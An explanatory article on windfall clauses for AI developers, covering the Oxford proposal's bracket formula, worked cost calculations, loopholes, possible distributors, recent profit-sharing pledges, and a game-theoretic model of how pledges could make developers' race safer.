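# Windfall clauses and advance profit-sharing pledges by AI developers

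## What a windfall clause is and why it was proposed

A windfall clause is a binding commitment by a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. The company making the commitment is the signatory, and the body that receives and passes on the money is the distributor. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed the idea in 2019 and 2020, and their version is still the standard one.

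*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) calls the promise an *ex ante* commitment, meaning that it should be in force before any single firm has a serious prospect of windfall profits. No law obliges a firm to sign, but a firm that has signed owes the money as it would under any other contract, so the clause is more binding than a statement of good intentions.

In *The Windfall Clause*, the full report behind the short paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set the threshold for a windfall at annual profits of roughly 1 percent of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. They found no company in history with profits that large. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06 percent of GWP.

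Above that threshold, the signatory must give part of its profits to benefit humanity broadly. The share rises with profits. In the Oxford version, small payments begin when profits are somewhat below 1 percent of gross world product, so that everyone can see the arrangement working before large sums are due. If profits never become that large, the firm owes little or nothing.

### From a principle to a contract

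The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the clause its name in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about machines far more capable than people. He proposed a "common good principle", under which people should build such machines only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. A firm could honour the principle by paying its shareholders as usual until profits reached a very high ceiling, he suggested a trillion dollars a year, and distributing everything above it to all of humanity. Because hardly any firm would expect to reach the ceiling, he thought the promise would cost almost nothing to make. He imagined the principle starting as a voluntary moral commitment, which governments might later write into law and treaty.

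For some years nobody took the idea further. O'Keefe explained why in *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. People at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, liked the idea but did not know whether company directors could lawfully agree to it. In the summer of 2018 they asked O'Keefe, then an intern, to research the question. He concluded that directors could, and that it was not a particularly hard case. The paper and the report grew out of that research. By the time the report appeared, O'Keefe had moved to OpenAI, which was one of the project's funders.

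The Oxford group changed Bostrom's sketch in two ways. They replaced his fixed sum with a share of world output, because advanced AI might make the economy grow so much faster that a profit that seems huge today could become ordinary. In the forecast they use, world output in 2060 is $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. A trillion dollars would be less than 0.4 percent of that, while their 1 percent threshold would be $2.68 trillion. They also let the firm keep part of every dollar of profit above the threshold. Under Bostrom's version, shareholders gain nothing from profits above the ceiling, which gives the firm a reason to stop there or hide the surplus.

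### Sharing the money

O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed the clause to distribute the gains from AI fairly. Earlier machines took over some tasks and created demand for others, so people found new work. If AI systems could do almost any job better and more cheaply than a person, that pattern might break, and income that now goes to workers would go to the systems' owners. There might be few owners, because AI companies gain from size, and a system that can apply what it learns in one field to another gives an advantage to firms already active in many fields. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore think it plausible that one firm, or a handful, could dominate worldwide. They call a windfall "unlikely, but not implausible" and acknowledge that economists disagree about both job losses and market concentration.

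Several harms would follow if a few shareholders kept the windfall. An extra dollar does less for a rich shareholder than for a poor family, so much of the good the money could do would be lost. Extreme inequality can breed unrest, and great wealth buys political influence, possibly for a very long time if the leading firm's position is stable. *The Windfall Clause* presents the clause as a kind of insurance for people whom technology has made unemployable through no fault of their own. The paper also argues that the terms are better settled before some parties are vastly richer and the rest resentful.

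Governments could tax the profits instead, which O'Keefe and colleagues also support. They propose a private pledge partly because it needs the consent of a few firms rather than a political majority. They also argue that a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it, and the leading AI firms are based in a small number of countries. The news site Vox argued in 2023 that if the US Congress taxed these profits, at most 1 percent of the money would reach poor people abroad.

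A company's reasons for agreeing are less obvious. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to win goodwill from customers, recruit scarce researchers more easily and face less risk of hostile regulation or expropriation. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. That evidence comes from ordinary corporate responsibility programmes, which people can see operating now. It is uncertain whether employees and voters would give the same credit for a promise that may never pay out, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the net benefit to firms is an empirical prediction.

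The argument for pledging early is stronger. A firm that thinks it has only a tiny chance of a windfall expects to give up little by pledging part of it. Once the firm can see the windfall coming, the same pledge means giving up a very large sum, and by then the firm also has the money and influence to resist.

### Calming the race

Later writers asked whether the clause could serve a different purpose, making developers more careful while they pursue the windfall, regardless of what happens to the money afterwards.

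Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, are each building an AI system so capable that whoever releases first will take almost the whole market. Each could release in a year, or spend four more months looking for dangerous faults. If both test, neither loses ground. But Alder cannot be sure that Birch will wait. If Birch skips the tests, Alder loses the market by testing, and if Birch tests, Alder can take the market by skipping them. Birch faces the same choice, so both may release untested systems, although each would prefer that both had tested. Fear of an accident gives each firm some reason to test, but only a limited one, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the firm and testing its own system does nothing to make its rival's safer.

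The temptation comes from the gap between winning and losing. Suppose that both firms have pledged half of the prize to medical research. The research gets 50 whichever firm wins, so the firms are competing only for the other 50. Each firm then has less to lose by spending four months on testing. This result depends on both firms having signed, or on the one that has not signed caring about the research. If Alder alone makes the pledge and Birch cares only about its own profit, Birch still has 100 to win and will hurry as much as before. The example also assumes that the firms are racing for money.

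This argument is nearly absent from the Oxford texts. The closest passage is in the short paper, where O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that sharing benefits across borders "could diminish adversarial international competition", but that is more about countries than companies. The full report discusses a development race mainly as a danger to the clause. Investors might prefer firms that had not signed, because those firms could offer higher returns, and the more public-spirited companies would then be less likely to win.

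The two purposes, which people often conflate, place different requirements on a pledge. Fair distribution requires only that the winning firm has signed and pays, even if nobody else knew about the pledge beforehand. A calmer race requires a large pledge that competitors know about and believe in years before any payment is due. Five percent of a windfall could pay for a great deal of poverty relief, but Alder and Birch would still be competing for 95 percent of it instead of 100.

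The two purposes conflict over incentives. Some object that the clause would weaken a firm's incentive to innovate. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that windfall profits are so improbable that they make up very little of a firm's present value, so giving some of them away should hardly affect what the firm does now. But the race argument depends on the pledge affecting what the firm does now. If a company discounts the windfall so heavily that signing is almost free, signing will not slow it down much either. The pledge would do most to slow a company whose leaders take the prize seriously, but signing would also look most expensive to those leaders.

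### Shares, profits and directors

Whether a pledge has any force depends on how company ownership and control work. A share of stock is a unit of ownership that usually gives its holder a claim on money the company pays out to its owners and a vote in choosing its directors. Companies can separate these rights by issuing non-voting stock, which carries only the claim to money. Founders often hold stock with extra votes, typically ten per share, according to Mondaq's *When Everyone Wants In*, an article on the financing of AI companies. A founder can therefore control a company while owning a modest part of it.

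The distinction matters for the clause because a firm could pay what it owes in shares. If a company with 100 shares creates 25 new ones and gives them to a charity, the charity owns a fifth of the company and every existing holder's stake shrinks proportionally, an effect called dilution. O'Keefe and colleagues say that such shares should be non-voting, which would give the recipients a share of the wealth but no say over the technology. They acknowledge that they largely leave aside who should control advanced AI.

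Profit is a year's income minus costs, which the Oxford report *The Windfall Clause* counts before income tax. Valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth. Because it reflects the profits they expect in the future, it can be very large while present profits are small or absent. Investors valued Anthropic, the developer of the AI system Claude, at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. That valuation alone would not trigger payment under a clause tied to profit. *The Windfall Clause* considers tying payments to stock market value instead, which managers cannot easily push down without angering shareholders, but a firm might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

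A company's directors would sign the clause on its behalf. They owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the interests of the corporation and its stockholders, so they cannot give away its money freely. The Oxford paper argues that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it, although a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars may at first look like a breach of that duty.

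### Whether anyone has signed

As of October 2026, no leading AI developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. A developer could have signed one privately, but that would defeat most of the purpose, since a secret pledge would not earn goodwill or reassure competitors.

In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, AABoyles (2020) asked users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, whether any major AI company would commit to a windfall clause by a 2025 deadline. The 121 forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance, and the question resolved as no.

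Companies have since offered other ways to share their gains. In *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval, and that OpenAI was among the companies exploring ways to share their profits. Unlike a windfall clause, Anthropic's pledge does not depend on profits reaching a certain share of world output. OpenAI had earlier capped what its investors could earn, an arrangement O'Keefe and colleagues considered related to the windfall clause.

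The developers very likely knew about the proposal. By 2023, two of its six authors worked at OpenAI and a third at Google DeepMind, according to Vox.

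## The 2020 Oxford proposal: what a signatory would owe

No developer has signed a windfall clause, so no company has negotiated final terms. The available terms are an illustration that O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020. They called it a proof of concept and warned that an ideal version might differ greatly, but it is exact enough to calculate what a company would pay at any level of profit. Its central part is the windfall function, a formula that sets the amount a firm owes based on its profits as a share of gross world product.

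### What the formula should achieve

O'Keefe and colleagues began with six criteria. Outsiders should be able to check easily whether a firm has paid what it owes (transparency), which avoids costly disputes and makes a court more likely to enforce the promise. The amount should depend on the size of the world economy when payment is due (scale-sensitivity, or "elasticity" in their short paper). It should also be large enough to ease the problems that motivate the clause, chiefly unemployment and inequality (adequacy).

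A firm should owe small sums before it reaches windfall profits (a pre-windfall commitment). These payments show the public that the arrangement works and make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant the promise to be legally binding. They also give the distributor a reason to set up its procedures while little money is at stake.

A signatory should always keep more money when it earns more (incentive alignment). Otherwise it might hold its profits down, for instance by buying equipment it does not need. The payments should also leave it able to reinvest and to compete with firms that have not signed (competitiveness).

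Adequacy conflicts with competitiveness because a firm cannot reinvest money it has given away. O'Keefe and colleagues address this by asking for very little until a firm is so profitable that it can hardly be struggling against its rivals.

### The brackets and two worked examples

The formula works like a progressive income tax, with four brackets and a higher rate in each successive one. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

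| Annual profits as a share of GWP | Rate on profits within the bracket | Share of all its profits a firm owes at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.8% |

The formula counts all pre-tax profits of the corporate group, whether or not they come from AI. A designated body such as the World Bank would supply the figure for world output. O'Keefe and colleagues found that only the oil company Saudi Aramco had profits above 0.1 percent of world output in 2018, when it earned about $111 billion and world output was $85.8 trillion. If it had signed, it would have owed 1 percent of the $25 billion above that threshold, or about $250 million.

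The 1 percent rate is about the share of pre-tax earnings that a typical large American company already gives to charity, and the 20 percent rate is slightly below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent. A signatory would in effect pay a second corporate tax on profits above the windfall threshold.

A firm whose profits equal 2 percent of GWP would owe nothing on the first 0.1 percent. It would pay a 1 percent rate on the next 0.9 percent, or 0.009 percent of GWP, and a 20 percent rate on the last 1 percent, or 0.2 percent of GWP. The total is 0.209 percent of GWP, a little over a tenth of the firm's profits.

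Their other example is in dollars. Suppose a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, which takes it to the threshold of 1 percent of world output. On the remaining $2.32 trillion it owes 20 percent, or $464 billion. In total, the firm owes $488.12 billion for the year and keeps about $4.5 trillion before tax. O'Keefe and colleagues chose the $5 trillion figure for ease of illustration and do not claim it is likely.

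The payment, about $488 billion, would exceed the roughly $428 billion Americans gave to charity in 2018. Whether it is enough depends on how many people it has to help. Divided equally among ten billion people, it comes to $49 each for the year, which would do little for someone who had lost a job in a rich country. If it went only to the poorest billion, each would get $488, a substantial addition to a very low income.

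Each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, so the total owed never jumps. If a firm instead owed 20 percent of all its profits once it crossed the 1 percent threshold, its bill at $2.68 trillion would jump from $24 billion to $536 billion, and its managers would have good reason to keep profits just below that level. Under the brackets, the firm owes 20 cents on the next dollar above the threshold.

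The 50 percent bracket is close to hypothetical, because a firm with a 20 percent profit margin would need sales equal to half of world output to reach it.

These rates are too low to do much to ease a race between developers, since a winner with profits of 2 percent of gross world product would keep nearly nine-tenths of them.

### What signing would cost

A firm pays nothing when it signs, but it may have to pay later. To estimate the cost of that possibility, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 and a 99 percent chance of never owing anything. If the firm succeeded, it would owe $488.12 billion every year forever.

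They then discounted the payments to present value, since the firm can invest the money until it is due. They used a rate of 10 percent a year, roughly the return that investors expect from internet software companies. The payments came to $64.9 billion in present value, and a 1 percent chance of owing them came to $649 million.

The proposal mistakenly multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. A dollar invested at 10 percent grows to $1.10 in a year, so the correct step is to divide by 1.1, or multiply by about 0.909. This small difference compounds over 41 years. With the correction, the stream is worth $107.9 billion and signing costs about $1.08 billion, two-thirds more than the published figure.

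O'Keefe and colleagues compared their result with the donations of the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, which gave $414 million in 2010 dollars. They concluded that signing would cost only 60 percent more than that. With the correction, signing costs 2.6 times as much as Gilead gave. But Gilead gave that sum in a single year, while the cost of signing covers all future years. Giving $414 million every year forever would cost more than $4 billion, discounted the same way. On their assumptions, signing is therefore still cheap for a large company.

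The choice of assumptions changes the answer far more than the slip does. Each row below assumes a payment of $488.12 billion a year forever, in 2010 dollars.

| Chance of the windfall | Years until payments start | Discounting | Expected cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | Multiply by 0.9 a year (as published) | $0.65 billion |
| 1% | 41 | 10% a year | $1.08 billion |
| 1% | 41 | 5% a year | $13.9 billion |
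| 10% | 10 | 10% a year | $207 billion |

A firm that gives itself a one in ten chance of reaching this level in ten years would face the cost in the last row, about 190 times the corrected estimate for 2019. The higher probability multiplies the cost by ten, and the shorter wait multiplies it by about nineteen. Ignoring inflation since 2010, the cost is roughly a fifth of Anthropic's 2026 valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

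Investors do not seem to expect anything so favourable. Discounted the same way, a one in ten chance of earning $5 trillion a year would be worth about $2.1 trillion before tax, twice Anthropic's valuation. But a company's leaders, who would negotiate the pledge, may be more confident than its investors.

In every row, the firm gives up about 9.8 percent of what its chance at the windfall is worth. Signing looked cheap in 2019 because that chance was worth only about $11 billion. Signing is therefore cheap only while the windfall is remote. The legal argument for the clause relies on the same low expected cost, so it also weakens as a firm's prospects improve.

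O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing is evidence that a firm does not expect a windfall soon, because directors who respect their duties to shareholders should become less willing to sign as a windfall gets closer. This is their answer to critics who warned that a signatory would appear to be announcing that it expected to become a giant, which might provoke politicians. If this argument is right, the clause has a selection problem, because the firms most willing to sign would be those least likely to pay.

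Another objection is that a promise cannot be both nearly free for the firm and very valuable to the public. O'Keefe and colleagues think it can, partly because shareholders discount distant payments heavily, while a lasting concentration of wealth is just as harmful if it starts in 2060. The table supports this, since halving the discount rate makes the same payments nearly thirteen times as valuable. They also argue that the public would benefit from reassurance even if the firm never paid anything. That is less convincing, because people who understand how unlikely payment is have little reason to feel reassured.

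### Present profits against the thresholds

World output has grown since 2018. If it is roughly $120 trillion in 2026, a signatory would start to pay when its annual pre-tax profits passed $120 billion, and the 20 percent rate would start at $1.2 trillion.

NVIDIA, whose chips many AI developers use, is already above the lower threshold of 0.1 percent of gross world product (GWP). In November 2026 it reported operating income of $77.5 billion for its latest quarter and $63.7 billion for the one before. Operating income excludes interest and investment gains, so it only approximates the pre-tax profit in the formula. But those two quarters alone total $141.2 billion, which would exceed 0.1 percent of GWP even if GWP were $141 trillion.

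A year earlier, NVIDIA's quarterly operating income was $36 billion. If each of the two quarters in between brought in between $36 billion and $63.7 billion, the company earned between $213 billion and $269 billion over twelve months and would have owed between $0.9 billion and $1.5 billion as a signatory. Four quarters at the latest pace would total $310 billion, about 0.26 percent of GWP, and NVIDIA would owe $1.9 billion.

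Under the same rule, Alphabet, Microsoft or any other company that signed would owe 1% of its pre-tax profit above $120 billion and nothing on profit below that. A firm with $150 billion in pre-tax profit would owe $300 million. These sums are small for such companies, but the pre-windfall bracket is meant to produce small sums. If the largest technology companies had signed in 2020, a distributor might by now have some experience of collecting and spending the money.

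Sceptics say that no firm will ever earn enough to owe a serious amount under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues respond that the clause is meant only for the case where one does, that advanced AI could make such profits possible, and that later versions could use lower thresholds. NVIDIA's results make the objection somewhat less persuasive than it was in 2020. Its quarterly operating income more than doubled in a year, and two more doublings would take it past 1 percent of GWP. At its current profit margin, however, that would require customers to spend about $1.8 trillion a year on its products, nearly four times the present pace.

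The Oxford proposal is aimed at firms that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall, not at chip suppliers such as NVIDIA. If most of the profit goes to those suppliers, a clause signed only by developers will collect little.

The formula also applies to each firm separately. Suppose ten AI companies each make profits equal to 0.9 percent of GWP. Their profits total 9 percent of GWP, but none has reached the windfall threshold, and together they owe 0.08 percent of GWP, or $96 billion in a $120 trillion economy. A single firm with the same total profit would owe 1.609 percent of GWP, or $1.9 trillion. Workers who had lost their jobs would be no better off with ten firms than with one, but the distributor would have one-twentieth of the money to help them.

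### Other ways to set the payment

O'Keefe and colleagues describe several alternatives to the brackets. The rate could rise along a smooth curve, although the public would find that harder to understand. Market value could replace profits as the measure, an option they consider especially promising. A developer that spends all its income on computing power may report losses for years while its market value rises sharply, and a formula based on market value would still apply to it.

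The share a company pledges could also depend on its odds of a windfall when it signs. Companies with better odds would pledge a smaller share, so that the expected cost of signing was similar for each. This might persuade a leading developer to join, but the companies most likely to earn a windfall would then owe the smallest share of it.

A firm could pay by issuing new shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value passed a set level. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using contingent convertible bonds, which turn from debt into shares only if a stated event occurs, in this case windfall profits. The nonprofit could hold the bonds from the day the firm signed. Paying in shares might ease the worry that investors would prefer firms that had not signed, because the firm could still offer new investors shares with a prior claim on the windfall.

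A nonprofit that receives non-voting stock cannot make the company pay dividends, so to get cash it must either sell its shares or wait for the directors to declare a dividend.

Another variant limits the total dividends each share can ever earn. Once a share reaches the limit, its further dividends go to the distributor. OpenAI similarly capped its first investors' returns at one hundred times their investment. Such a cap takes money directly from the few investors who would otherwise become extraordinarily rich, but for them it has the same weakness as Bostrom's fixed ceiling.

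O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how the formula should account for taxes. They tentatively suggest that a well-designed global tax could replace the payment, and that an independent body could decide whether a particular tax qualified.

### How a firm might avoid paying

A firm with the profits in the 2060 example could save hundreds of billions of dollars a year by escaping the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues consider three ways it could do so.

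A signatory could avoid payment by booking its profits in a subsidiary, parent or sister company that never signed, much as firms move profits between countries to reduce their taxes. Under the proposal, the parent company would sign and the profits of every subsidiary would be counted, wherever they were earned, so moving money within the group would not reduce what it owed. This is easier because a parent company's accounts already include its majority-owned subsidiaries. Companies in which the signatory held only a minority stake would be harder to cover, and the contract would need to define which affiliates count.

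The firm could instead pay its profits out to shareholders before the distributor collected its share. This would not lower the bill, since the formula counts profits before dividends, but it might leave the firm without the money to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that American companies may pay dividends only from the surplus left after accounting for debts, including what the firm owes under the clause. They acknowledge that this protection disappears if the clause is not legally binding when payment is due.

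The third route is to sell the AI system to a company that has not signed. Under the proposal, the sale price counts as profit. Suppose the system is worth $6 trillion and the clause takes two-thirds, a much higher rate than in the illustrative brackets. Whether the firm keeps the system or sells it for the full $6 trillion, its shareholders get $2 trillion and the distributor gets $4 trillion. If the firm sells for $4.5 trillion, the shareholders get only $1.5 trillion. Directors therefore have no reason to accept less than the full value, and a sale at that price gives the distributor as much as it would have received without the sale.

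That answer works for a firm that already has a system worth trillions, but not for one that sells much earlier. Suppose again that a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of a windfall in 2060. That chance is worth about $11 billion to a buyer that has not signed, but only about $10 billion to the signatory, which would have to share the windfall. Both gain from a sale at $10.5 billion. The price is far below 0.1 percent of world output, so the signatory would owe nothing on it, and the buyer would owe nothing on a later windfall. Directors who thought only of their shareholders would have a reason to sell. A drafter could prevent such a sale by forbidding the signatory to sell important AI assets to anyone who does not accept the clause.

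O'Keefe and colleagues expect that other loopholes remain. They also raise the deeper problem that a firm with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend its opponents in court, or bribe and threaten officials.

The distributor would be the other party to the contract, so it would have the right to sue. To strengthen its position, O'Keefe and colleagues propose choosing courts with broad jurisdiction and a good record of enforcement, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the company. They also suggest giving it access to any AI system that would help the firm in litigation. These measures would help in an ordinary legal dispute but, as O'Keefe and colleagues recognise, would do much less against a company that had become powerful enough to ignore the courts.

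### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues judge a distributor by whether it spends the money effectively, whether anyone can hold it to account, whether people accept its decisions as legitimate, and whether AI companies are willing to deal with it. They sketch three designs for such a body.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would have experts in fields such as public health and economics make grants to the projects that did the most good for the money. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and no manager could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. Outsiders usually cannot sue a charity for misusing its funds. In the United States, that task generally falls to state attorneys general, who have little incentive to pursue it. The fund's charter would therefore give an independent third party the right to inspect the fund's work and sue its managers.

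The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. Its trustees would owe legal duties to those beneficiaries and could pay the money out or invest it for later generations. The trust might also buy the successful company or some of its assets. The purchase would return part of the money to the company's investors, which might make them more willing to accept the clause.

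The AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, with separate teams for areas such as health and infrastructure. The funding body would include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives. The signatory could supply its own AI systems instead of cash, but only if a team had asked for them. Otherwise, it could settle its debt with products that nobody needed.

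The expert fund and the trust show how effectiveness can conflict with legitimacy. Equal payments are easy to defend to the public, but the charity evaluator GiveWell has found that some health programmes, including malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash. An expert fund could pay for those programmes, but it would give a small group of managers control over hundreds of billions of dollars that belonged, in principle, to everyone.

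Later work on the trust keeps the common ownership but changes the order of payment. In Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a recorded talk, Anna Yelizarova presents a trust that would belong to all of humanity but pay a basic income to the poorest people first, gradually raising the income floor as more money came in. The Future of Life Institute has worked on the legal form, investment rules, payment method, governance and funding of such a trust, and also puts the most economically vulnerable first. The order matters because $488 billion a year could provide meaningful sums to a billion very poor people, but only token sums to everyone.

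Paying the poorest first makes the clause less useful as insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI, since many of those workers might live in rich countries. An office worker in Ohio replaced by an AI system would be among the last to be paid.

An organisation called the Windfall Trust now exists, but it is not yet the global fund in the sketch. It describes itself as a nonprofit that guides society through the economic transition to AI, and much of its published work is for governments. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* launched a policy guide and observed that few policymakers were developing specific responses to AI's economic effects. Its *Brief #12* noted that American proposals for public stakes in AI companies would benefit US citizens and raised questions about inequality between countries.

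Other researchers want to share more than money. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, including Yelizarova (2025), define benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and of access to them. They warn that billions of people, especially in poorer regions, could be unable to use the technology meaningfully. A windfall clause would address that problem late, if at all, because it provides no substantial money until a company becomes extraordinarily profitable.

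## A race model with a profit pledge in it

The case that a windfall clause could make developers more careful rests largely on a mathematical model of a race between them. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute published the model in 2013, and another group added a profit pledge to it in 2021. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, so a reader can check how a pledge would change firms' behaviour and which assumptions the result depends on.

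### The race without a pledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, which measures how fast it could build the system without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score finishes first.

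The safety level the winner chose is also the probability that its system works as intended. At a level of 0.7, the winner has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

Teams rate outcomes from 0 for a disaster to 1 for winning safely. A team rates a rival's safe win at 1 minus the team's own enmity (e), so a team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins safely, and one with enmity 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

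Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two firms from the earlier example, both have an enmity of 0.5, that Alder's capability is 0.2 higher, and that both firms know this. If Alder chose a safety of 0.8, Birch could overtake it by choosing a safety just below 0.6. Winning would then be worth almost 0.6 to Birch, while letting Alder win would be worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Birch would therefore cut its precautions, and Alder would have to cut its own to stay ahead.

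The undercutting stops when Alder's safety has fallen to 0.4. To overtake, Birch would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. Winning at that level is worth 0.2 to Birch, the same as a win by Alder (0.5 × 0.4). Neither firm can now gain by changing only its own choice, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

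Alder was ahead from the start and still wins, so the racing only raises the chance of a disaster from zero to 60 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum, and average the risk over all possible leads. A higher maximum makes the race safer, because the gaps between teams tend to be wider and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. Lower enmity also makes the race safer, as does having fewer teams in most cases.

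The race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities, a result the researchers had not expected. With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give no risk if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. The risk is 19 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 23 percent if both teams know both capabilities.

The three researchers acknowledge that real teams might feel more enmity towards some rivals than others and have only a vague idea of how far ahead anyone is. They also leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival win.

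### Adding the pledge

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives every firm in this race the same windfall clause. The winner must donate a fixed fraction of the prize, the pledged share (τ), to good causes. Firms may value those causes less than their own profits, and donation enmity (d) measures how much less. When d is 0, a firm values the prize going to the causes as much as keeping it, and when d is 1, it considers the prize going to the causes no better than a disaster.

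The table gives a firm's expected payoff when the winner's safety is s.

| Outcome | Without a pledge | With a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| The firm wins | s | [(1 − τ) + τ(1 − d)] × s |
| A rival wins | (1 − e) × s | [(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)] × s |

The donated part, τ(1 − d), is the same in both rows, because a firm gets the same satisfaction from the donation whoever makes it. Coming second is therefore less of a loss. Without a pledge, a firm that loses misses a fraction e of what the winner gets. With a pledge, it misses a smaller fraction:

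reduced enmity = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

The winner's safety is now its lead divided by this reduced enmity, again up to a maximum of 1. If firms value the causes as highly as their own profits (d = 0), pledging half the prize halves their enmity. If they pledge the whole prize, enmity falls to zero for any d below 1. No firm then gains anything by finishing first, and the winner takes full precautions.

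The next table again uses Alder's lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, with a donation enmity of 0.2. The second row uses roughly 10 percent, the share that the Oxford brackets would take from a firm earning 2 percent of gross world product.

| Pledged share | Winner's safety | Alder's expected payoff | Birch's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| about 10% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
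| 50% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A pledge of 50 percent reduces enmity from 0.5 to 0.28 and cuts the chance of a disaster from 60 to 28 percent. The Oxford rates only cut that chance to 56 percent. Alder does best with a pledge of 65 percent, the smallest that lets it take full precautions. With a larger pledge, Alder gives away more money without making its system any safer.

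Alder gains even though it would have won without the pledge, because a safe system that earns it a third of the prize is better than a 40 percent chance of the whole. But this depends on Alder valuing the causes. A firm that cares only about its own profit gets nothing from a rival's victory, a donation or a disaster, so its enmity and donation enmity are both 1. Its reduced enmity is then also 1, and even a 99 percent pledge leaves its safety unchanged, because the pledge shrinks what the firm could gain by rushing and what it would lose in a disaster by the same proportion.

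A pledge therefore works only on firms that would lose more in a disaster than their own share of the prize. They could also lose an existing business, the lives of the people who run the firm, or the good the donations would have done.

### When firms would agree to it

Bova and colleagues first suppose that firms choose a pledge early, before anyone knows who is ahead. A firm that joins a full pledge will receive a payoff of 1 − d, since the race will be safe. It should join if that is more than its expected payoff from racing without a pledge. The highest donation enmity (d) at which it would still join, which they call the donation enmity limit, is therefore 1 minus that expected payoff.

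With two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety in the unpledged race averages 0.77. Each firm has an even chance of winning, so a safe outcome is worth 0.75 to it on average (the midpoint of 1 for winning and 0.5 for losing). Its expected payoff is 0.75 × 0.77, or 0.58, and the limit is 0.42. Firms would thus pledge the entire prize to causes they value only 58 percent as much as their own profits.

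The limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous. These figures follow from the published formulas for the case where firms know each other's capabilities once the race is under way.

| Firms | Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk of disaster without a pledge | Donation enmity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 32% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 0.56 |
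| 2 | 2 | 1 | 42% | 0.71 |

With three firms, the limit already exceeds the enmity. A firm would sign even if it would rather see a competitor win than the prize go to the causes, because the pledge removes a one in three chance of disaster. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous to get signatures, since the negotiations might fail and leave everyone worse off.

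Firms are keener to escape a worse race, whether by a pledge or by other means. If the two firms in the first row could bind themselves to take full precautions and keep their profits, each could expect 0.75, which is better than a full pledge whenever donation enmity is above 0.25. The advantage of the pledge is that nobody has to inspect the precautions. Firms choose to take precautions because they no longer gain by cutting them, and outsiders can check a payment more easily than the safety of an AI system.

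### Early and late pledges

Firms might instead wait to pledge until they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues find that a late pledge is often easier to agree on, because firms can choose the smallest share that makes the leader fully safe. Alder and Birch could settle on 65 percent. An early pledge has to allow for a neck-and-neck race, where only pledging the whole prize guarantees safety.

Unless the leader would have been fully safe anyway, some late pledge suits both firms whenever donation enmity is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is now the leader's safety without a pledge. This limit is 0.71 for Alder and never below 0.5. The limit for early pledges is higher than the limit for late ones only in some very dangerous races, where both are high.

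Bova and colleagues conclude from this that early pledges are credible. They argue that firms that would gladly sign after learning their positions in the race have no reason to abandon a pledge they made earlier.

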